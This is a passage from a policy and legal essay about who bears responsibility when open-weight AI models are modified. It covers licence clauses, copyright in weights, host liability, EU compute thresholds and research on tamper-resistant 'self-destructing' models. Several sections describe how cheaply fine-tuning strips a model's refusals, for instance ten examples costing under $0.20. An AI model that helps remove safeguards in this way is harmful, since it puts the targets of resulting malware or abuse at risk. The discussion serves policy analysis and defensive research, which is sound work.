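> 2. You must not knowingly modify the weights so that the model performs a task in Schedule A that it refused or failed at on release.
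> 3. If you share the weights or a derivative, you must name the base model and first get the recipient's agreement to these terms.
> 4. We warrant that no attack of a type listed in Schedule B and costing $100,000 or less will raise the model's score on Schedule A tasks above the stated limit.
> 5. Anyone injured by a breach of clause 2 or 3 may enforce that clause.

Clause 1 makes permission depend on compliance. To rely on the clause in a copyright suit, the developer would have to prove that it owns copyright in the weights and that the recipient therefore needed its permission.

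To enforce clause 2, the developer would have to prove who changed the weights, what the model could do before and after the change, and that the modifier knew what the change would do. The word "knowingly" protects a firm that accidentally weakens refusals while training a model on medical notes. It also gives a careless firm an excuse, so a stricter developer might require modifiers to repeat the safety tests before they share anything.

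A breach of clause 3 is easier to detect, because anyone can check whether a public download page names the base model and includes the licence. The developer would still need proof that the uploaded model derives from its own. It would also need a record of who agreed to the terms, which a website can keep by making people click to accept them before downloading.

Clause 4 reverses the positions. The person relying on the warranty would have to carry out one of the listed attacks within the budget, show that the model exceeded the limit, and show what loss this caused them. The $100,000 budget is only an example, and a developer would probably choose the highest budget at which its model still passed its own tests.

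Clause 5 is for the hospital in the ransomware example. The hospital would have to prove that somebody broke clause 2 or 3 and that the breach led to its injury. Clause 5 doesn't let the hospital enforce the warranty against the developer, and few developers would agree to a clause that did.

### Copyright in weights

If a developer owns the copyright in its weights, anyone who copies them needs permission, even if they got the file from a third party and have never seen the licence. Without copyright, recipients may not need permission, and the developer has to rely on an agreement with each of them.

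Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, think US law probably doesn't protect weights, mainly because copyright requires a human author. In its March 2023 guidance on applying this rule to AI-generated material, the US Copyright Office compared someone who writes a prompt to a client instructing an artist, since the machine determines how the instructions are carried out. Henderson and Lemley extend the comparison to training, where engineers choose the data and the method, but software rather than a person sets each of the billions of values.

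Henderson and Lemley also argue that weights are functional. The US Copyright Act does not protect procedures, processes or methods of operation, and weights are in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs. A developer could reply that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, even though people cannot easily read it. They distinguish object code from weights because software produces object code from source code that programmers write, whereas nobody writes the weights in any form.

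A developer might instead claim copyright in its selection of training data. US law can protect a compilation even if the compiler doesn't own the items in it, but only if the selection or arrangement is creative. Henderson and Lemley doubt that scraping whatever is available and filtering it automatically would qualify. It is also unclear whether the weights reproduce the dataset in the sense that copyright requires. AI companies would find it awkward to argue that the weights do, because authors suing them make the same argument.

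The software that runs a model has a stronger claim to protection, since people wrote it. But users can generally load the weights with other software, so licensing its own code gives the developer little control over the model.

Henderson and Lemley were predicting how courts would answer a question that none had settled when they wrote. A judge might see more creativity in the design of a training process than they do, particularly if a small team selected the examples by hand. Their argument seems strongest for large models trained on much of the public internet, which include many of the models that worry regulators.

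*Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) accepts that weights may lack a valid author but suggests that the EU's separate database right could protect them as a collection of numbers. That right rewards investment, so it doesn't require creativity. It would also cover the weights of a fine-tuned model, which could give whoever fine-tuned it their own rights. However, the right is generally limited to database makers based in the EU, so it may not help American and Chinese developers.

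### Conditions and broken promises

Even a developer with a valid copyright cannot treat every breach of its licence as infringement. US courts distinguish between conditions, which limit the permission a licence gives, and covenants, which are promises that accompany that permission. Someone who copies a work while violating a condition has no permission and may be infringing copyright, whereas breaking a covenant is a breach of contract.

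The leading case on free software licences is *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2008. Robert Jacobsen ran a project that gave away software for controlling model trains. A competitor copied some of its files into a commercial product without the attribution and other notices that the licence required. The court held that those terms were enforceable copyright conditions, partly because the licence gave permission "provided that" users met them. Jacobsen could therefore seek an injunction for infringement even though he had charged nothing for the software.

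Calling a licence term a condition doesn't always make breaching it copyright infringement. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010), players of World of Warcraft had breached the game's terms by using a program that played for them. Another federal appeals court held that this breach didn't make them infringers, because the condition must be connected to one of the rights that copyright gives an owner.

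If copyright protects weights at all, a ban on removing safeguards should pass this test more easily than a ban on writing malware. Copyright owners have the exclusive right to make adapted versions of their work, and fine-tuning produces an adapted version. Writing malware with a lawfully copied model doesn't so obviously involve any of the owner's rights. A developer should therefore make its permission to modify the weights conditional on leaving the safeguards in place, as clause 1 of the sample does.

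### People who never agreed

Without copyright, a developer needs a contract with the person it wants to sue, and the requirements for making one online are modest. People who download Llama or Stable Diffusion from the official pages have to click to accept the terms, and Henderson and Lemley think most US courts would regard this as a contract. Many courts also accept terms that users never clicked to accept, as long as the website displayed a prominent link to them.

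A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, so licence terms become harder to enforce when somebody shares the model file again. Henderson and Lemley found Stable Diffusion models on an outside service that displayed no terms, and report that people regularly upload models with the licence altered or missing.

In the ransomware example, the pseudonymous modifier may have clicked to accept the company's terms before downloading the original model. If so, the modifier broke them by removing the safeguards and again by publishing the altered model without the licence. But the criminals downloaded that model from a page with no terms, so they agreed to nothing. The clause requiring the terms to be passed on to later users failed because the modifier left them out.

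A contract can require each recipient to bind the next, but it cannot itself bind the next recipient. If copyright protects the weights, that recipient would need a licence to copy them, so much depends on whether a court would recognise copyright in the weights.

### When copyright law displaces the contract

Even if a developer has a contract, federal copyright law may override, or preempt, its terms. The US Copyright Act preempts state law that creates rights equivalent to copyright. Contracts are a matter of state law, and a term restricting how people copy or modify something can resemble such a right. Preemption can apply even to material that copyright doesn't protect, because Congress may have left that material free for everyone to use.

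Federal appeals courts disagree about how far this goes. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), one court enforced the licence for a database of telephone listings even though it assumed the listings had no copyright. It reasoned that a contract affects only its parties, whereas copyright applies to everyone. Many other courts have followed that approach.

The federal appeals court that covers New York took a stricter view in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius, which transcribed song lyrics but did not own their copyright, accused Google of copying the transcriptions in breach of Genius's website terms. The court held that the Copyright Act blocked the claim. A developer with uncopyrightable weights would be in a similar position if it tried to stop people from copying or adapting them.

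In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), the social media company X sued a firm that collected and sold public posts. Judge William Alsup, a federal trial judge in California, considered whether X's standard terms would undermine the purposes of copyright law. He ruled that X could not use them to build a private copyright system over material it didn't own. He distinguished such terms from a negotiated contract between sophisticated parties, and said that copyright law would not displace state privacy law, which serves a different purpose.

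A ban on removing safeguards closely resembles a copyright owner's right to control adaptations. Under these decisions, that resemblance helps the developer sue for infringement if copyright protects the weights, but makes preemption more likely if it doesn't. The developer's best reply would be that it wants to prevent poisonings and cyberattacks, not to control who may adapt its model. That aim resembles the privacy interest that Alsup accepted. The reply would be more convincing for a clause limited to specific harmful tasks than for one that also prevented competition.

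Henderson and Lemley similarly expect bans on competition to be the hardest terms to enforce and think a small portion of responsible-use terms might be enforceable. They still regard many licences with such terms as probably unenforceable and advise policymakers not to rely on them until a court has decided a test case.

### Who else could enforce the terms

The developer may not want to sue. It could spend years pursuing an individual with no money, and the publicity might draw attention to how easily somebody had altered its model. Partnership on AI points out that usually only the rightsholder or someone it appoints can enforce a licence, and suggests that enforcement may need funding.

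A long-running lawsuit tests whether someone who doesn't own a piece of software can enforce its licence. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a US charity, sued the television manufacturer Vizio in a California court in 2021. Vizio's televisions contained software under the GNU General Public License, which requires companies that distribute the software to make its source code available. The Conservancy doesn't claim to own the software, but it bought televisions and argues that the licence exists partly to benefit buyers like itself.

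In December 2023 the court refused to reject that argument before trial. Two years later it ruled for Vizio on a narrower point, finding that the company did not have to ensure that modified software would still work properly on its televisions. The right to enforce a licence therefore doesn't settle how much the licence requires. Other courts don't have to follow these rulings, because a trial court made them.

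The hospital would have a harder case than the Conservancy. Its computers were the target of the altered model, but it never received a copy, and none of the licences in the table expressly gives victims a right to sue. The sample includes clause 5 for that reason. Even with that clause, the hospital could sue only those bound by the contract, which would include whoever modified the model but perhaps not the criminals.

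Hosts have enforced licence terms without going to court. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face removed a model that someone had fine-tuned to imitate the singing voice of China's leader, Xi Jinping. The company's staff cited a restriction on political uses in the licence of an underlying project. Because Hugging Face controlled its own website, it could remove the model without proving copyright or a breach of contract to a judge. The example shows that terms written by private companies can restrict political expression as readily as dangerous uses.

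### What a developer could win

If the developer identifies the modifier and wins, damages for breach of contract would normally compensate it for its own losses, not the hospital's, which are far larger. A company that gives its model away may struggle to show any loss. It might point to harm to its reputation, but that would be difficult to value.

US copyright law lets an owner claim damages within a fixed range without proving a loss, as long as the owner registered the work in time. To register its weights, a developer would have to persuade the Copyright Office that they qualify for copyright protection.

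An injunction could order the modifier to take down the upload and delete their copies, but like any takedown, it would not remove copies that other people already had. Terminating the licence would not remove those copies either. A company might delete the weights when its permission ends, but someone who has already ignored the ban on removing safeguards is unlikely to delete the modified model on request.

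Meta's experience with the first Llama model shows how quickly these remedies lose their value. Meta initially gave the weights only to people who applied for access and accepted restrictive terms, but somebody leaked the weights through BitTorrent. According to Henderson and Lemley, Meta sent copyright takedown requests to websites that hosted copies, then gave up as the copies multiplied and people began to contest the requests.

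The anonymity and distance that would hinder the hospital also hinder the developer, as Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues noted in *Self-Destructing Models* (2023). They added that developers may lack the money to monitor how people use their models, and argued for technical protection as a last line of defence.

As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce responsible-use terms. The licences of many image generators contained terms that would prohibit intimate images of people without their consent, yet people were making such images. When the San Francisco City Attorney sued the owners of websites that offered to make them, he relied on California law rather than a model licence. The lack of lawsuits has given people who modify models little reason to fear the terms, though it doesn't prove that the terms are invalid, since developers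 may have decided that suing wasn't worth the cost.

### How often terms survive

Three large studies have measured whether licence terms stay with a model as people adapt it and build it into software. They cover different stages of this process, and none tested whether people obey a ban on removing safeguards.

The most relevant study, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), collected data on 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and compared the licences of base models with those of their derivatives. The derivative had a different licence label in 14.98% of 320,065 pairs, or about 48,000 cases. Most changes were from commercial or restrictive licences to permissive licences or those that require people to share derivatives on the same terms. Derivatives that dropped Gemma's licence were most often labelled Apache 2.0 or MIT, even though Google's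 terms required anyone sharing a derivative to give recipients a copy of the agreement.

About 85% of the pairs kept the same label, so most people who declare a base model don't relabel its licence. But the study could follow only relationships that uploaders disclosed. Someone who wants to hide the origin of a stripped model can omit the base model's name, and the model would then not appear in these figures.

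Terms seem to disappear much more often when developers build models into applications. Jewitt and colleagues (2025) traced popular Hugging Face models into 136,375 software repositories on GitHub. They classified 128,568 of 362,424 links between a model and a repository (35.5%) as licence violations. Only 0.4% of repositories that used a model with a machine-learning licence had a licence of the same kind.

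That 35.5% depends heavily on how the researchers defined a violation. Under a set of compatibility rules from the European Commission, the rate was 3.2%. Jewitt and colleagues argue that those rules miss the restrictions in AI licences, which require applications to include the original terms. That criticism is fair, but their own method may overcount. They looked for code that loads a model, and such code often downloads the weights from Hugging Face when run. A developer who shares only the code may not be distributing the model and may have no duty to pass on its licence.

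The researchers also calculated that choosing a different licence for the application would resolve 86.4% of the conflicts. This suggests that most developers were careless about licences or didn't understand them, rather than trying to evade restrictions. Better tools could correct many of those mistakes but wouldn't prevent deliberate violations.

People often fail to meet even the small demands of permissive licences. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined 28,724 chains in which a dataset, a model and an application all carried permissive labels. Of the 4,077 models in those chains, 95.8% did not include the licence text, and only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. Of the applications that used models with both, only 5.75% preserved the model's copyright notice.

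Compliance is much better in conventional software, where 74.2% of the GitHub applications in the same audit had their own full licence text and copyright notice. Habits on Hugging Face could therefore improve, perhaps if the site refused uploads without a licence file. At present, though, a developer that relies on each recipient to pass on several pages of restrictions is asking for far more than most people do when they only have to copy a text file.

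The best available evidence on bans on removing safeguards is the thousands of altered models that journalists found on Hugging Face. Some derived from Llama and Gemma models whose terms addressed the practice. The Financial Times may have broken Meta's terms itself when it removed the safeguards from Llama 3.3, which illustrates why such a clause needs an exception for research and journalism. Henderson and Lemley say that some companies have already used their terms to intimidate researchers looking for weaknesses in closed models.

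### Firms with assets

Supporters of licences can concede most of this and still defend them, because many users of open models can be identified. A company that sells medical software, for example, has a name, an address, customers and money. It probably accepted the terms on the official download page, and its lawyers, investors or insurers may ask whether it complied. If it loses the right to use the model, it may have to rebuild its product.

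The legal objections are also weaker against such a company. It cannot easily claim that it never saw the terms, and it may be willing to sign a negotiated agreement, which Judge Alsup treated differently from standard terms imposed on the public. If the agreement includes a promise to pay for the model or for support, courts are also less likely to find that copyright law displaces it.

Licences could reduce accidental harm. A clause requiring companies to repeat safety tests after fine-tuning might catch a medical model that had stopped refusing dangerous requests. A developer might also cite its licence terms as evidence that it took care. But licences work best on firms with assets to lose, and those firms don't usually remove a model's safeguards in order to commit crimes.

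Strict terms could also drive away the firms they are best able to bind. Partnership on AI warns that responsible AI licences conflict with open-source norms and may push users towards models with fewer restrictions, which could reduce investment in the safest models. A company that dislikes a testing clause can switch to a comparable model under Apache 2.0, as long as one is available.

A legislature could remove some of that competitive pressure by making the clause compulsory. California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, already does this for a different safeguard. It requires certain developers to put hidden markings in AI-generated content, and their contracts must require licensees to keep the system's ability to add them. If a developer learns that a licensee has removed this ability, the developer must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using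 the system.

A similar law for safeguards against harmful tasks would avoid some of the problems with purely private terms, because the duty to stop using the model would come from the statute and would not depend on whether copyright protects the weights. The developer would still have to discover a change to the safeguards and know whom to notify, and a law that applied only to licensees might not cover someone who got the weights from a third party. Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislatures to prohibit harmful uses directly, so that the prohibition also applies to users who never accepted a licence.

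## The case for holding modifiers, hosts and deployers responsible instead

Supporters of the third position would rely mainly on laws that bind modifiers, hosts and deployers directly, whether or not they accepted a licence. They argue that duties should fall on whoever knows how someone is using a model and can stop them, and that the original developer is rarely in that position after release.

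### Knowledge and control

In the ransomware example, the company published a model that refused to write malicious code. The modifier chose the new training data, the host could read the altered model's description, and the criminals picked the hospital. The company knew none of this, and popular models have too many derivatives for a developer to inspect each one. Alibaba's Qwen models have 151,448 derivatives on Hugging Face, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*.

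Slater takes his main example from outside AI. California's Digital Age Assurance Act, enacted in 2025, requires operating system providers to ask for users' ages at account setup and to pass an age range to applications. This suits Apple and Microsoft, which already run account systems, but not Linux, a free operating system that volunteers and small organisations distribute in many versions, some without central accounts. After open-source developers objected, legislators excluded anyone who distributes an operating system or application under terms that let recipients copy, redistribute and modify it. Colorado took a similar approach. Slater concludes that open projects should still be regulated, but that each party's duties should reflect what it knows and controls.

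The amendment probably weakened the age law only slightly, because most people use operating systems from companies that can still collect ages. A similar exemption in a law on dangerous models would exempt the models in dispute. Slater's principle also supports some duties on original developers, who fully control a model until they publish it and can learn a good deal about it by testing. The principle is mainly a reason not to make them monitor copies they no longer hold.

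Another Californian dispute concerns the AI Transparency Act, which requires developers to revoke the licences of users who disable the hidden markings it mandates. GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs objected that open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable so that people can rely on each other's work, and that the Act already covers anyone who modifies and deploys a system. They proposed that developers describe good practice in their documentation instead.

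The Software Freedom Conservancy, the charity that sued Vizio, published a template letter accusing the companies of purposely misunderstanding open-source licensing. "Irrevocable" is too strong a word for some licences. The GNU General Public License, for example, ends automatically for people who break its terms. But ending a licence for a breach of its own terms is different from ending it for a breach of a separate statute.

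### Harm that depends on deployment

Slater also cites Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who argue that safety is not a property of a model. Their 2024 essay uses the example of phishing, in which a fraudster tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The harm comes from the page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so training it to refuse would not help it distinguish the fraudster from an office manager. An email provider that checks links has a better chance of catching the fraud.

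This reasoning favours rules for deployers. A clinic that uses an open model to advise patients knows who they are, what a wrong answer could do to them and whether a nurse will check the answer. The original developer knows none of this, and the same model might be adequate for drafting the clinic's newsletter.

The argument is weaker when the output is dangerous in almost anyone's hands, such as a workable recipe for a nerve agent. It fails for child sexual abuse images, which are harmful however people use them. The EU ban on sexual imagery therefore applies to providers as well as deployers.

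### What a duty to prevent modification would cost

People download weights largely because they can change them. During the debate over SB 1047, Tech Policy Press' *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* said a duty to prevent misuse or modification was fundamentally incompatible with sharing a model openly. The final bill was narrower than that, calling for reasonable protections against "unsafe" modifications. But a developer that could not separate unsafe changes from safe ones might have had to block both, or keep the weights private.

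Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, considers who would lose most if models resisted modification. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the graphics processors that AI depends on. Governments and companies elsewhere cannot train a leading model, but they can download a small one and adapt it to local needs on ordinary servers. A model that resisted all further training would be much less useful to them. A model that resisted only harmful training would avoid this problem, so the strength of the objection depends on whether engineers can build one.

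### The router precedent

American regulators have tried making manufacturers prevent one harmful kind of modification. In 2014 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted rules for devices that use the 5 GHz band, including Wi-Fi routers, after some devices operating outside their permitted settings interfered with weather radar at airports. The rules required manufacturers to secure their software so that nobody could make a device transmit on frequencies or at power levels the FCC had not authorised.

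Many router owners replace the built-in software, or firmware, with open-source versions such as DD-WRT and OpenWrt to add features or to fix security flaws after the manufacturer stops issuing updates. Few of them want to interfere with radar. In March 2015, however, the FCC issued guidance that asked manufacturers how they prevented people from installing third-party firmware, and named DD-WRT.

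After widespread protest, the FCC removed that reference in November 2015 and said it was concerned only with changes that put a radio outside its permitted limits. The router maker TP-Link still locked third-party firmware out of its US models in early 2016, citing the rules. Blocking everything was presumably simpler than protecting the radio settings separately. Its competitor Linksys did protect them separately and kept some of its routers open to third-party firmware.

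In August 2016 the FCC settled with TP-Link, which had sold routers that could exceed US power limits. TP-Link paid $200,000 for that violation and agreed to work with open-source developers and chip makers on ways to allow third-party firmware without breaking the radio rules.

This is good evidence that companies may respond to a narrow duty by locking more than it requires, even after the regulator has said that it doesn't want them to. But the FCC kept the duty to protect radio settings, and Linksys complied without locking out its customers because it could separate the radio controls from the rest of the router's software. If a model's harmful abilities are harder to separate from its useful ones, a legislature should expect more overreach than the FCC encountered.

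### The industry letter and its signatories

The best-known recent defence of open weights is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a July industry letter that more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August. It argues that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and let customers keep control of their data without depending on a single supplier. It also argues that outside researchers can find and repair weaknesses in open models, while closed models may fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

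The signatories accepted that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They opposed prohibition and premature restrictions, and wanted protections that address real and demonstrated harms. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, read the letter as an attempt to prevent a US government ban or limit on open models.

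The signatories' argument against prohibition doesn't establish who should be responsible instead. They did not ask for new duties on modifiers, hosts or deployers, and their admission about tracing is a problem for anyone who does, because a rule that punishes modifiers is of limited use if investigators can't find them. The demand for demonstrated harm is also easier to accept for fraud, which happens often enough to provide evidence, than for a biological attack, where it would mean waiting for one to happen.

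Many signatories would profit from wider use of open models. Nvidia and AMD sell the chips that run them, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers, Together AI and Fireworks charge for access to models others have published, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies. Hugging Face hosts the files and might face new costs if the law held hosts responsible for them. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted that Google and OpenAI joined within days, although they mostly offer closed models.

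Anthropic, which declined to sign, faced the same complaint from critics including the White House adviser David Sacks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that a ban would shield American developers like Anthropic from competition but said this had never been his goal, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. These interests are a reason to check both camps' factual claims, especially about whether open models help attackers or defenders more.

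### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

Some rules already shift duties down the supply chain, as the AI Act does when a company builds someone else's model into its own system. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive and the proposed US AI LEAD Act would both treat some modifiers as if they had made the product.

The AI Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, modifiers become providers only if they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than one third of the computing used to train the original model.

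Suppose a developer used 3 × 10^24 operations to train a model with 70 billion parameters. The threshold is a third of that, or 10^24 operations. By a common estimate, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). The developer would therefore have used about 7 trillion tokens, and a modifier would need about 2.4 trillion to reach the threshold.

Removing a model's refusals takes far less compute than that. Gomes cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues, who compromised the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples for less than $0.20. Training the 70-billion-parameter model on a much larger dataset of 10 million tokens would take only about 4 × 10^18 operations, roughly 1/240,000 of the threshold.

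The guidelines use a different threshold if the modifier doesn't know how much computing the developer used and cannot estimate it. For an ordinary general-purpose model, this threshold is one third of 10^23 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^22. That is one thirtieth of the threshold in the example, so some modifiers may come under the rules with less computing if the developer keeps its figures secret. It is still nearly 8,000 times what the modifier used to remove the refusals. For models with systemic risk, the threshold is one third of 10^25 operations.

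Gomes calls this a regulatory blind spot because the most dangerous modifications need very little computing power. The Commission, however, wanted to identify modifications so extensive that the original provider could not reasonably foresee how they would change the systemic risk. That reasoning implies that the original provider may be able to foresee smaller changes, including the removal of refusals, and should consider them in its own assessment.

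But only providers of models with systemic risk have to make such an assessment. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The model in the example falls below this threshold, so unless the Commission designates it individually, neither the original developer nor the person who removes its safeguards has to assess systemic risk.

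Even when a modifier crosses the threshold, the resulting duties might not achieve much. The modifier of a model without systemic risk must document the changes, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the new training data, but has no general duty to test whether the model has become dangerous. If the original model had systemic risk, the fuller duties apply, including notifying the Commission.

A regulator could argue that removing safeguards significantly changes a model's systemic risk even if it takes little computing, since the one-third compute figure is only an indicator. The European Commission's *General FAQ* makes that argument harder to sustain, because it says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when they exceed one third. However, the guidelines are not legally binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

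The European Commission expected few modifications to meet the one-third rule at first and said its approach might change. That approach does not appear to have changed yet. In May 2026, the download page for the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still gave the original date of 18 July 2025 and showed no revision. In late August, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* still included the rule.

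### Criminal laws aimed at modified models

Criminal law can hold a modifier responsible without a computing threshold. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which the United States and most European countries have joined, generally requires its members to criminalise making or distributing certain hacking tools. The offence covers programs designed or adapted primarily for computer crime, if the maker or distributor intends others to use them that way. It excludes tools for authorised security testing.

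The modifier in the example might be guilty under such a law if they trained the model on ransomware and advertised it to criminals. Prosecutors would find it harder to convict someone who removed all of a chatbot's refusals and published the result for general use. The altered model might write malware, but it would also write fiction and answer medical questions, so a court might not accept that the modifier had adapted it primarily for crime.

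The UK government proposed a more specific offence in its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025. The offence covers making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply a tool for creating child sexual abuse images, and carries a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The definition of a tool includes information in electronic form, which should cover a file of weights or an add-on that changes what an image generator produces. Police would not need to show that the accused had created any images with the tool.

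Such an offence works best for a model with one obvious criminal purpose. A legislature could instead prohibit removing safeguards, much as US copyright law restricts breaking the digital locks on films and software. This offence, like a licence clause with the same prohibition, would need exceptions for research, journalism, security work and accidental changes.

### Host liability and the Ultraman rulings

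A host usually has a known address and can delete a file without finding the person who uploaded it. Its responsibility depends more on the general law about user uploads than on the rules for model providers. The Commission's guidelines do not treat a host as the provider of a general-purpose model merely because someone else put the model in its repository.

The EU's Digital Services Act protects hosts from liability for illegal material as long as they don't know about it and remove it promptly when they find out. It also prevents governments from imposing a general duty on hosts to monitor what users store. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act blocks many claims that treat a website as the publisher of its users' material, though how it applies to model weights is unsettled. Neither law gives the hospital an easy claim. A model without refusals is often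 lawful in itself, so even a host that knows about it may have no duty to take it down.

Chinese courts have considered the responsibilities of AI services and platforms in two cases about Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. In one, decided in February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled against a company whose website used another firm's model to generate pictures of the character for its users. The court ordered the company to pay 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) and take measures to stop producing the pictures. It refused to make the company remove Ultraman from the training data because the company had not trained the model, so the remedy covered only what the deployer could control.

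The second case concerned a platform where users could create and share LoRAs, small files that adapt an image generator to a particular character or style. Some users had trained LoRAs on pictures of Ultraman, which let others generate new pictures of him. In 2024 the Hangzhou Internet Court ruled that the platform had not directly infringed copyright but had contributed to its users' infringement. It ordered the platform to stop and pay 30,000 yuan, and a higher court upheld the decision that December.

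The Hangzhou court did not require proof that the platform knew about each file. It considered that the platform made money from the service, that Ultraman was famous, that the infringing material was easy to notice and that the platform had failed to take reasonable precautions. Courts elsewhere could use similar factors to decide when a host should have known that a model was harmful.

The comparison has limits. Ultraman is recognisable in a preview image, but a host can't tell from a list of model files which ones can write working ransomware. The platform also went well beyond storing files by providing the tools for training LoRAs and generating pictures. A host that promotes a model as suitable for crime, or runs it for paying customers, would resemble the platform more closely than one that only keeps a copy.

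### Modifiers whom nobody can find or sue

The main objection to relying on modifiers and deployers is that the worst of them may be anonymous, abroad or without money. Gomes accepts that liability encourages commercial actors to behave well but does not address non-commercial misuse. Amodei made a similar point about banning Chinese models, arguing that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". A duty on deployers would improve the clinic's conduct but have little effect on the ransomware group.

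One reply is that a legislature could require hosts to verify the identity of people who upload widely used models, respond to warnings and remove models whose makers advertise them for crime. Hosts would not have to predict every use of every file. Like any takedown, removal would hinder casual users more than determined ones.

Strict rules might also drive uploaders to less cooperative sites. Gomes argues that restrictions without supervised alternatives push activity out of sight, and cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. He also cites a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using prohibited AI tools. Both examples make displacement plausible, but neither measures what happens when a host removes a model. Copying files is far easier than smuggling chips, but the inconvenience of leaving a popular host may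 still deter many people.

Gomes himself would put controls in the hardware, with chips that keep a verifiable record of large training runs. That could help governments monitor the development of powerful models. It would not solve the problem of easy safeguard removal, because he proposes recording only runs above a computing threshold, and a few minutes of fine-tuning would probably fall below it. Older chips would also remain outside the system for years.

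Insurance could help victims when there is nobody to sue. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed compulsory liability insurance for advanced AI systems. If commercial deployers had to carry it, a small company could pay for at least some of the damage it caused, and insurers might charge less to firms that tested their models after fine-tuning. The ransomware group would not buy a policy, but AI companies and hosts could finance a fund to compensate victims like the hospital's patients, as motor insurers in Britain do for victims of uninsured and untraceable drivers.

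Such a fund would have to decide which losses an AI model had caused, and insurers would have little experience on which to base prices. Very large disasters could exceed any realistic coverage limit. If original developers had to contribute, they would bear part of the cost of other people's modifications, which supporters of downstream responsibility want to avoid.

The third reply is a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from some legal claims if it meets specified conditions. Without one, the risk of being sued can discourage developers from testing their models. A developer that discovers how easily someone can remove its model's safeguards has produced evidence that a victim's lawyer could use against it, whereas one that never tested can say it didn't know. An early version of California's SB 813, from 2025, would have let approved private bodies certify AI models, and developers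 could have used the certificate as a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage.

Testers may need protection from criminal law too. In November 2025 the UK government proposed changing its Crime and Policing Bill so that approved AI developers and child-protection organisations could check whether models produce child sexual abuse images. The Manhattan Institute uses "safe harbour" differently, to mean an exemption from competition law that would let AI companies cooperate on security if they regularly released capable open-weight models that had passed independent risk evaluations. This exemption would reward testing before release but would not protect a developer from a suit by the hospital.

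A broad liability shield for developers could leave the hospital with nobody to sue if the modifier had disappeared. The shield's value to the public would depend on whether developers had to run a tampering evaluation to qualify for it. If the law made modifiers, hosts and deployers solely responsible, original developers would have no liability to be shielded from, and so less reason to run the evaluation.

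## Whether released weights can resist adaptation, and how a legal test could measure it

It makes sense to base a developer's legal protection on a tampering evaluation only if the evaluation can distinguish strong safeguards from weak ones. Researchers have spent several years trying to build safeguards that survive tampering and to measure how long they last. Their results indicate what a statute could realistically require and how a regulator could check compliance.

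### Early attempts to block a task

In 2023, Henderson and colleagues proposed self-destructing models, based on a method they called task blocking. They wanted a model to stay useful for its intended work, while adapting it to a chosen harmful task would be no easier than starting from scratch.

Task blocking trains a model to remain bad at a harmful task even after someone fine-tunes it, whereas ordinary safety training aims only to make the model behave well as released. In each round, the training software copies the model, fine-tunes the copy on the harmful task for a few steps and measures how well it performs. The software then adjusts the original weights to make this simulated attack less successful. It also trains the model on a useful task, because otherwise the easiest way to block the attack would be to make the model bad at everything.

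The experiment used a very small language model, BERT-tiny, and a collection of professional biographies. The model had to remain good at identifying each person's occupation but become hard to adapt for identifying their gender. Gender stood in for the kind of personal characteristic that a repressive government might want to detect automatically.

Even a model with random weights learned to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples, so Henderson and colleagues made this harmful task harder by replacing the pronouns with "they" and "their". After 50,000 rounds of task blocking, they attacked the model by searching through 50 fine-tuning configurations, and repeated the search six times with different data. The blocked model learned to identify gender about as poorly as a model with random weights did, but still classified occupations well. Simulating attacks of 16 steps during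 training protected the model against real attacks of up to 1,000 steps.

They measured this by comparing two attackers who have the same examples of the harmful task and can each try many fine-tuning methods:

> advantage of the released weights = best score after fine-tuning the released weights − best score after fine-tuning random weights

If the result is zero or less, the released weights give the attacker no head start. This test helps in thinking about a legal standard because it subtracts what the attacker could have done without the model. But almost no large language model could meet it. Random weights trained on a few hundred examples cannot produce a coherent sentence, so any model that can still write gives the attacker an advantage.

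In the experiment, the researchers blocked one task, which they had chosen in advance and had data for. They also preserved one useful task by training on it directly. They left larger models, and attackers with plenty of data, to later work.

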